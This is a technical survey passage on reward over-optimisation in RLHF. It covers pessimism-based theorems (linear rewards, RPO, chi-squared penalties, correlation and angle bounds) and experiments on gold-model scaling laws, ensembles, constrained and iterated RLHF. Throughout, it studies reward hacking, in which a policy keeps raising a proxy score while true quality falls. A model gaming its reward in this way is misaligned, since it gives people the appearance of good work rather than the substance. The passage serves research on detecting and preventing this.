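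## Theorems that do bound the true reward, and their assumptions

A reward model with a tiny average error can still lead to the worst possible policy, so a guarantee about true reward has to assume more than a low average error. Some theorems assume that the true reward belongs to a known family of functions, others that it agrees with the proxy in some measurable way, and others that the reward model's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

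### Why a pessimistic score works

Most of these results use a version of the same argument. Suppose that, after removing the arbitrary constant for each prompt, a developer knows a number $u(x,y)$ that is at least as large as the size of the reward error on every response. The pessimistic score $\hat r - u$ then never exceeds the true reward. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average pessimistic score, and let $\pi^*$ be any other policy. Then

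$$J_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u].$$

The first step holds because the pessimistic score is a lower bound, the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises it, and the third because $\hat r$ is at least $r - u$. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose responses have low uncertainty. The result doesn't depend on the uncertainty of the trained policy's own responses. Without the penalty it would, and that uncertainty could be very large because training favours overrated responses.

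In the three-answer example, the reward model overrates answer C by 3 and is right about A and B. With $u = 3$ for C and 0 for the others, C's pessimistic score is 0, and the best policy always gives answer B.

This guarantee applies to the policy at the end of optimisation and does not imply monotone improvement. The pessimistic return is usually below the true return at the current policy, so it usually isn't a minorizer, and a single update can raise it while lowering the true reward. Choosing the reference policy as $\pi^*$ still limits the total harm to twice the average uncertainty on reference responses. The main difficulty is obtaining a valid $u$.

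### Rewards that are linear in known features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive $u$ from the comparison data. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, such as the activations in a language model's last hidden layer. Only the weights are unknown. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the weights and a region around it that contains the true weights with high probability. The algorithm scores each policy by the worst weights in that region:

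$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\bar\phi_\pi - v)}.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $v$ is a fixed reference vector and $f$ is the width of the region. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared responses differed along each direction in feature space. The square root, written $\kappa(\pi)$ below, is large if the policy depends on feature differences that labellers rarely saw.

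In the first section's three-response dataset, labellers compared the first response with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. If each response has its own weight and $v$ is the first response's features, the penalty on the third response is about 32 times the penalty on the second. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the third response's penalty at 90% confidence is larger than any score it could gain by winning its single comparison, so the algorithm chooses the first response.

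The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for an invertible $\Sigma$,

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\kappa(\pi^*),$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on the range of possible rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They also construct a problem with four possible actions in which the policy that maximises the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times, and the results matched the theory. The ordinary estimate of the weights became more accurate with more data, but its policy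 did not improve.

The constants are too large to give a useful guarantee at realistic scale. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, $1/\gamma$ is about 150. With 4,096 features, $C = 1$ and $\kappa(\pi^*) = 1$, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 then takes about nine billion comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues published about 65,000.

A developer can check part of the assumption by computing $\kappa$, which needs no new labels for any policy because the matrix $\Sigma$ depends only on the prompts and responses. Linearity is harder to check, because a held-out test examines it only on responses like those in the dataset. An additional feature that matters only for unusual responses would hardly change the test result. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a full neural network. They suggest heuristic substitutes and regard InstructGPT's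 penalty for moving away from the original policy as a form of pessimism.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, still assume a linear reward but analyse the training process end to end, instead of relying on the consistency of the fitted reward. Under a condition on feature coverage, they prove a generalisation bound of order $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halves the bound. The result also covers policies trained by gradient ascent, which are closer to those used in practice than exact maximisers are.

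### Pessimism as an extra training loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, drop the linear form and allow any bounded class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that contains the true one. Instead of a fixed confidence region, they use the objective

$$\max_\pi \min_{r' \in \mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r'(x,y) - r'(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathcal L(r')\Big\}.$$

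The response $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a baseline policy, $\mathcal L(r')$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The inner minimum is over reward functions that fit the data well but score the policy poorly relative to the baseline. No such function exists if the comparisons clearly support the policy's responses. The policy gets a low value when labellers never saw responses like its own, because such a function then probably exists.

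Solving this directly would require a search over reward functions for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, which gives the policy a closed form, $\pi_{r'} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r'/\beta)$. They then use this formula to write the reward in terms of the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same substitution. The result is a simple loss, which they call regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

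$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big].$$

The added term is the usual supervised loss on baseline responses. In their experiments, these are the responses that labellers preferred.

In a small example, three responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that writes c half the time minimises it. Adding the supervised term, which favours a, leads to a policy that always writes a.

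For the max–min objective, with $N$ comparisons and rewards between 0 and $R$, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(K^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}.$$

The coverage coefficient $K$ is the largest ratio, over reward functions in $\mathcal R$, of the average error on the responses of $\pi^*$ to the root-mean-square error on the dataset. The term $\iota$ is $\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)}$, where $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the class $\mathcal R$.

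With $R = 1$, $K = 1$, no KL term and 60,000 comparisons, the bound is $0.069\,\iota$. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of all networks with seven billion 16-bit parameters, simple counting gives an $\iota$ of up to about 280,000. The bound is then about 19,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting parameters probably overstates the relevant complexity of a trained network, but a useful numerical guarantee would need a far smaller $\iota$ and a way to justify it.

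The practical RPO loss also assumes that the reward class is roughly convex, which is required to swap the maximum and minimum. This would hold if, for any two networks in the class, a third could reproduce the average of their scores. Networks with a fixed architecture generally don't have this property. Huang and colleagues prove that without it, a loss of this form can fail even when the data cover a good policy well.

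Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| | First model, DPO | First model, RPO | Second model, DPO | Second model, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model (%) | 77.3 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

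In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time on the first model and 54% on the second. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly above 50%. The training curves support the proposed mechanism more directly, because the probability of the preferred responses fell much less under RPO than under DPO.

### Why a chi-squared penalty works where KL doesn't

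The method of Huang and colleagues avoids the convexity assumption. It penalises the average probability ratio

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on reward error then gives, for every policy,

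$$J_r(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,C(\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The second step holds because $\varepsilon\sqrt C - \beta C$ is never larger than $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, whatever the value of $C$. Maximising the proxy reward minus $\beta C(\pi)$ therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward. Comparing the result with any policy $\pi^*$, as in the general argument for pessimism, and choosing the best $\beta$ gives

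$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}.$$

A KL penalty cannot replace $\beta C$ here. In the heavy-tailed example of the previous section, one policy had a KL divergence of 0.0045 and a chi-squared divergence of about $10^{16}$. The KL penalty would be almost zero for this policy, even though the reward model's average accuracy gives no useful information about it.

In the three-answer example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.095 and the best $\beta$ for competing with answer B is about 0.034. The penalised policy gives B 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, so its true reward is 0.577. With a KL penalty, the true reward is at most about 0.504 for any coefficient.

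The inequality compares the trained policy with $\pi^*$ using only the coverage of $\pi^*$, which is called single-policy coverage. Methods without pessimism generally need all-policy coverage, where the data must cover every policy the algorithm might choose, including bad ones. If $\pi^*$ never makes a response more than 10 times as likely as the reference policy does, $C(\pi^*)$ is at most 10. But $C$ can grow quickly with response length. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 at every token, $C$ is about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

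Huang and colleagues' algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), trains on comparisons directly, like DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$, χPO uses $z + \log z$. The extra $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from an added KL penalty, which is there because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, as it does for answer A above. Their theorem states that for a suitable $\beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

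$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, $R$ is the largest true reward, and $V$ limits the reward differences implied by the policies. A developer can measure or clip $V$. The theorem also assumes that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated the compared responses, and that the network can represent the ideal penalised policy for the true reward. A developer cannot confirm this last assumption without knowing the true reward. It plays the same role as Liu and colleagues' assumption that the reward class contains the true reward.

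### How sensitive the result is to the coefficient

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the two penalties differ. A safe answer with reward 0.5 makes up half of the reference policy's responses. Two rare answers have probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with true reward 1 and the other with 0. The remaining responses have reward 0. With about 13% probability, none of the $n$ comparisons includes either rare answer. The data then cannot distinguish the true reward from one that swaps the rare answers' rewards, so the reward model may learn the swapped version.

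For $n = 1{,}000$ and a reward model that has learned the swap, the optimal penalised policies have these true rewards:

| Coefficient $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.487 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.498 |
| 0.145 | 0.470 | 0.465 |

The chi-squared penalty keeps the true reward close to 0.5 across the range, while the KL penalty fails at the two smaller coefficients. A well-chosen KL coefficient works in this example. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that every coefficient can fail.

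Their experiment has a similar pattern. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with baseline summaries. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
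| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the two methods perform within a standard error of each other, but χPO tolerates long training and weak regularisation far better. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$.

Tolerance matters because the best $\beta$ depends on $C(\pi^*)$, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids this problem, but the bound then grows with $C(\pi^*)$ instead of with its square root.

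The result also assumes that a single score can represent people's preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a similar guarantee for general preferences, which can be circular. They construct two problems in which the data cover an ideal policy well, since no response is more than twice as likely under that policy as in the data. Any algorithm, given any amount of data, has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems.

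### Correlation on the reference policy

The theorems so far derive the reward model's accuracy from assumptions about how it was learned. *Correlated Proxies* instead assumes that the finished proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy. In one example, average traffic speed is the proxy for short commutes, and the two correlate under typical human driving. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy while earning less true reward than the base policy.

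A lower bound on true reward follows from such a correlation. Let $\rho > 0$ be the correlation, and let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards, all for a single prompt under the base policy $\pi_0$. Write $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ for the gains in true and proxy reward when moving from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_r}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\hat r}}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \Vert \pi_0)}\right).$$

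The proof divides each reward by its standard deviation and splits the proxy into $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$, so the chi-squared bound limits how much its average can rise.

In the three-answer example, the correlation under the reference policy is 0.68. After one KL-penalised update, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.0041, and the actual gain is 0.0044. After three updates, the bound no longer guarantees a gain, and the true reward has in fact fallen.

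If the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated, one way of changing the policy always raises the true reward. Multiplying each response's probability by $1 + c(\hat r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r])$, for a positive constant $c$ small enough to keep all probabilities positive, raises the true reward by exactly $c\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_{\hat r}$. A chi-squared penalty produces this policy until some probability reaches zero. In the example, such policies can raise the true reward from 0.499 to 0.585. A KL penalty instead multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score, which is close to the factor above only when every score is small relative to $\beta$.

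A developer can estimate the correlation by collecting human ratings of reference responses, and *Correlated Proxies* links the correlation to how well a learned reward generalises to such responses. But the estimate, like a measured error variance, can miss rare overrated responses such as answer C and make the proxy look too good. Noisy ratings make a good proxy look worse. The correlation must also hold within prompts, because training cannot change which prompts users send. A reward model that merely gives higher scores on easy prompts could have a high overall correlation but be useless for choosing between responses to the same prompt.

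### Stopping when the direction is no longer safe

Another approach assumes a limit on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. For one prompt, expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so each reward defines a direction of steepest increase. If these two directions differ by at most $\theta$, any policy change within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's direction is at most 90° from the true reward's, so it cannot lower the expected true reward.

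The three-response example from the previous section shows how this gives a stopping rule. Its true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and its proxy rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. The angle between the two rewards is about 25°, so changes within 65° of the proxy's direction cannot lower the true reward. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent moves along the proxy's direction until the worst response has probability 0, the middle one 0.47 and the best one 0.53. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move probability from the middle response to the best one. That direction is 85° from the proxy's, so training stops, with a true reward of 0.76.

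In this case, continuing to optimise would have raised the true reward to 1. But a different true reward at the same angle from the proxy would have fallen, and the developer cannot tell which of the two is correct. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same trade-off. Its early-stopping rule prevented a fall in true reward in every test case, but on average gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

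For language models, the angle is much harder to estimate than the correlation. With a single prompt, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the two rewards over responses drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Almost all of these are meaningless strings of tokens, so labellers would spend nearly all their time rating text the policy will never write. A reward model could also be excellent on sensible responses and still have a large angle to the true reward, or be poor on them and have a small angle.

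### Staying within the data

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), assigns lower values to actions outside the support of the behaviour policy, which represents the available data. The paper proves that policy optimisation with these values produces policies that take only supported actions, so the reward model doesn't have to score responses that contain unsupported ones.

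The values in this procedure come from the reward model's scores, so monotone improvement in them is improvement in a regularised proxy return. It would extend to the true reward only under the further assumption that the reward model is accurate enough on all supported responses. Support alone doesn't imply this. In the three-answer example, the reference policy sometimes gives answer C, so C is supported, but the reward model still overrates it.

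Support is also difficult to define for language models, which give every token some probability. A practical definition needs a threshold, but a threshold on token probabilities only weakly constrains the probability of a whole response. If every token in a 100-token response just meets a 1% threshold, the response has a probability of $10^{-200}$, and no dataset of comparisons would contain it.

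### Uncertainty estimates from the reward model itself

A developer could also train the reward model to estimate $u$. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this with a model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each response. RLHF then maximises the mean minus a penalty:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y).$$

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) cites several related methods, including penalties based on ensembles of reward models. The general argument for pessimism applies to all of them, provided the penalty $\lambda u$ is at least as large as the error on every relevant response. Otherwise, the penalised score is another proxy and is not guaranteed to bound the true reward.

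The condition could fail because of how *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* measures uncertainty. During training, the method stores the reward distributions of recently sampled responses, treats them as samples from the data distribution, and calculates each new response's uncertainty relative to them. As the policy changes, the stored distributions come from its own new responses. A kind of response that was unusual at first could then look normal because the policy has produced it often, without any new human judgement.

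*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty-aware reward models on accuracy and calibration, meaning whether their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Good calibration is a weaker condition than the theorem's because it is an average over test data, while training selects responses with unusually high scores. If the error exceeds $\lambda u$ on 5% of responses, 16 independent samples have a 56% chance of including at least one such response, and one whose reward is overestimated is especially likely to have the highest score.

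*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses regret, which compares a policy on each prompt with the best policy under a given reward. It defines the true reward as an aggregate over a population of users with different preferences, and measures the distance between distributions with the Wasserstein metric, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

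Worst-case regret and worst-case reward can favour different policies. Suppose two responses have proxy scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and each true reward could differ from its score by up to 0.2. Always writing the first response maximises both the proxy score and the worst-case reward, which is 0.4. But if the true rewards are 0.4 and 0.7, that policy's regret is 0.3. Writing the first response 62.5% of the time lowers the worst-case regret to about 0.19 and the worst-case reward to about 0.36. Minimising worst-case regret thus spreads probability over responses that the reward model cannot reliably rank.

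Both calculations hold only if the limit of 0.2 is correct. If the first response's true reward is 0.1, a policy that always writes it earns a quarter of the supposed worst case. A developer cannot get this limit from the proxy scores alone and would have to estimate it from human judgements of the responses the new policy writes.

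## What experiments and deployed models show about over-optimisation

Researchers need to measure the reward model's error on the trained policy's responses to calculate the bounds on true reward. They could use human ratings, but they would need many at every stage of training. Most experiments on over-optimisation therefore replace human raters with a second, larger reward model and treat its score as the true reward.

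### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this design systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their "gold" reward model was a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy using only a proxy's score, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores as the policy changed.

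Both terms of the true-gain identity are measurable in this setting, because the rise in reward error equals the rise in proxy score minus the rise in gold score.

Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy score with PPO, in most runs without a reference penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses without changing the policy's parameters and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$.

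With both methods, the gold score, which stood for human preference, rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. PPO was therefore still increasing the proxy reward it was trained to maximise when the gold score fell.

### The fitted curves

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, whose gold score is set to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each method, and the lower rows of the table follow from these formulas by calculus.

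| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.

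Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at short distances. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the first few updates are safe.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning barely changed. The distance at which the gold score peaks depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest gain in robustness can move the peak much further out. If the ratio is 3, cutting $\beta$ by a fifth more than doubles the distance.

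More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four times as much new data raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL.

The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the fastest growth the KL bound allows for light-tailed scores. The gold score fell, which rules out independent, normally distributed errors, because with such errors it would have kept rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

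### Test accuracy is a weak guide

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and data, but they found only weak evidence for this. The theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives one reason to doubt any such rule, because it shows that the speed of learning also depends on how much the scores vary across the responses the policy currently generates.

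Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, which ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy under the accurate model has a true reward of 0.503, barely above the initial 0.5, while the best policy under the inaccurate model reaches 0.600. Lowering the coefficient to 0.01 would raise the accurate model's result to 0.79, but a developer couldn't tell from its accuracy that the penalty needs changing.

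### A KL penalty that acts like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a reference penalty of varying strength. At any given KL from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping".

This is close to the exact theory, in which unpenalised updates pass through the same policies that a reference penalty gives at different strengths.

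PPO departed from the theory in one respect. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other runs. They also remark that PPO's limit on each update, which keeps the policy near a recent version of itself, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit reference penalty, though they don't know why. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

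KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimisers. Both the rise and the later fall in gold score took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-$n$. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does when many small updates move in the same direction. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one algorithm may therefore be too loose or too tight for another.

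### Other optimisers and other judges

Over-optimisation also occurs with methods such as DPO, which use neither PPO nor a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the objective for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on length.

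These results also matter for the proofs about policy updates. DPO trains on a fixed dataset and uses no surrogate objective computed from fresh samples, so errors in that surrogate cannot cause its decline.

Qi and colleagues' run against a learned reward model showed the same pattern in 2026, again with a language model as the judge.

Using a gold model instead of human judges limits what these curves can show. The gold model has its own errors, and the policy could exploit them as it does the proxy's. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold and proxy models came from the same GPT-3 family. If both overrate the same outputs, their scores rise together and the experiment misses a failure that a person would notice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the gap between labels and what people intend. The curves are good evidence that optimising against a small model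 trained to imitate a large one eventually lowers the large model's score, but they don't give the KL at which a model trained on human comparisons would start to get worse.

### Ensembles of reward models

Pessimism is the standard theoretical remedy, and an ensemble is a simple way to try it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

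Suppose the five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them score another 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. The second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it also has the higher variance-penalised score, 1.5 to 0.

The experiment followed the gold-model design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model 7 billion. Human labellers disagree roughly a quarter of the time or more, so Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

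For best-of-$n$ with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ways of combining reward model scores (the mean, the lowest score and a variance penalty) improved the final gold score over a single reward model. The improvement was about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation up to $n = 12{,}500$, but the mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

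Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a reference penalty, the two conservative combinations reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended with a clearly lower gold score. The stronger penalty limited good changes to the policy as well as bad ones, which fits the early-stopping account.

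With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only about 20% when the objective penalised variance. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some of the models overrated, and the variance penalty discouraged this. Using four models worked about as well as using five, but using three was noticeably worse.

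An ensemble can only reveal errors that its members don't all share. If each of five models independently overrated a response with probability 10%, all five would do so once in 100,000 cases. But Coste and colleagues' models shared a pretrained network and all their data, and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. When all five make the same mistake, the variance of their scores is zero and the lowest score is still too high. Random label flips don't test this case, because they create errors without a consistent direction. If human labellers consistently preferred flattery, for example, every model in the ensemble would learn the same preference.

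Ensembles also take more computation, since the developer has to run every model on every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single 7-billion-parameter reward model. In its experiments, this estimate tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did. The comparison also included an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but the paper claims an advantage only over ensembles of similar total size.

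An estimate that tracks the gap is useful as a warning, but it can rise and fall with the error while staying well below it, and the guarantee from pessimism would then not apply.

### Aiming for a reward instead of maximising it

If the true reward peaks at some level of proxy reward, a developer could try to reach that level and stop. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues call this level the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how much a reply's wording overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether it matched the reference's intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics as the true reward.

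In one study, maximising each proxy on its own made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The best pair of proxy values differed from the two separate peaks because the proxies are correlated. The study's most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring both proxies to hit their targets. During training, it raised the weight on a proxy that was below its target and lowered the weight, even below zero, on one that was above.

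The method from Moskovitz and colleagues beat ordinary PPO and stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and targets 10% too high brought over-optimisation back. The method therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the proxy point, and finding that point requires access to the true reward, which they list as a weakness. They reduce the computation needed by adjusting the targets within a single run, but this search also queries the evaluation metric repeatedly.

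With only one reward model, the constraint adds little beyond a stopping rule. The policy closest in KL to the reference policy at a given proxy reward has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ for some $\beta$, which is also the form an ordinary KL penalty produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a single-reward-model version as a baseline, with a learned reward model and a gold model to locate the target. The advantage in the original experiment came from having several proxies, since fixed weights can't keep each one at its own target throughout training.

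### New comparisons as the policy moves

All of these remedies keep the reward model fixed. A developer can instead collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, which keeps it accurate on the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of equal length, with a new reward model each time. If distances add up and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

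$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 20$, the formula predicts a reward of 5.0 after one round and 12.0 after four. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds $k$, so each extra round adds less. The formula can't hold for very large $k$, because the predicted reward grows without limit, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

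In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and most settings used eight random seeds. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

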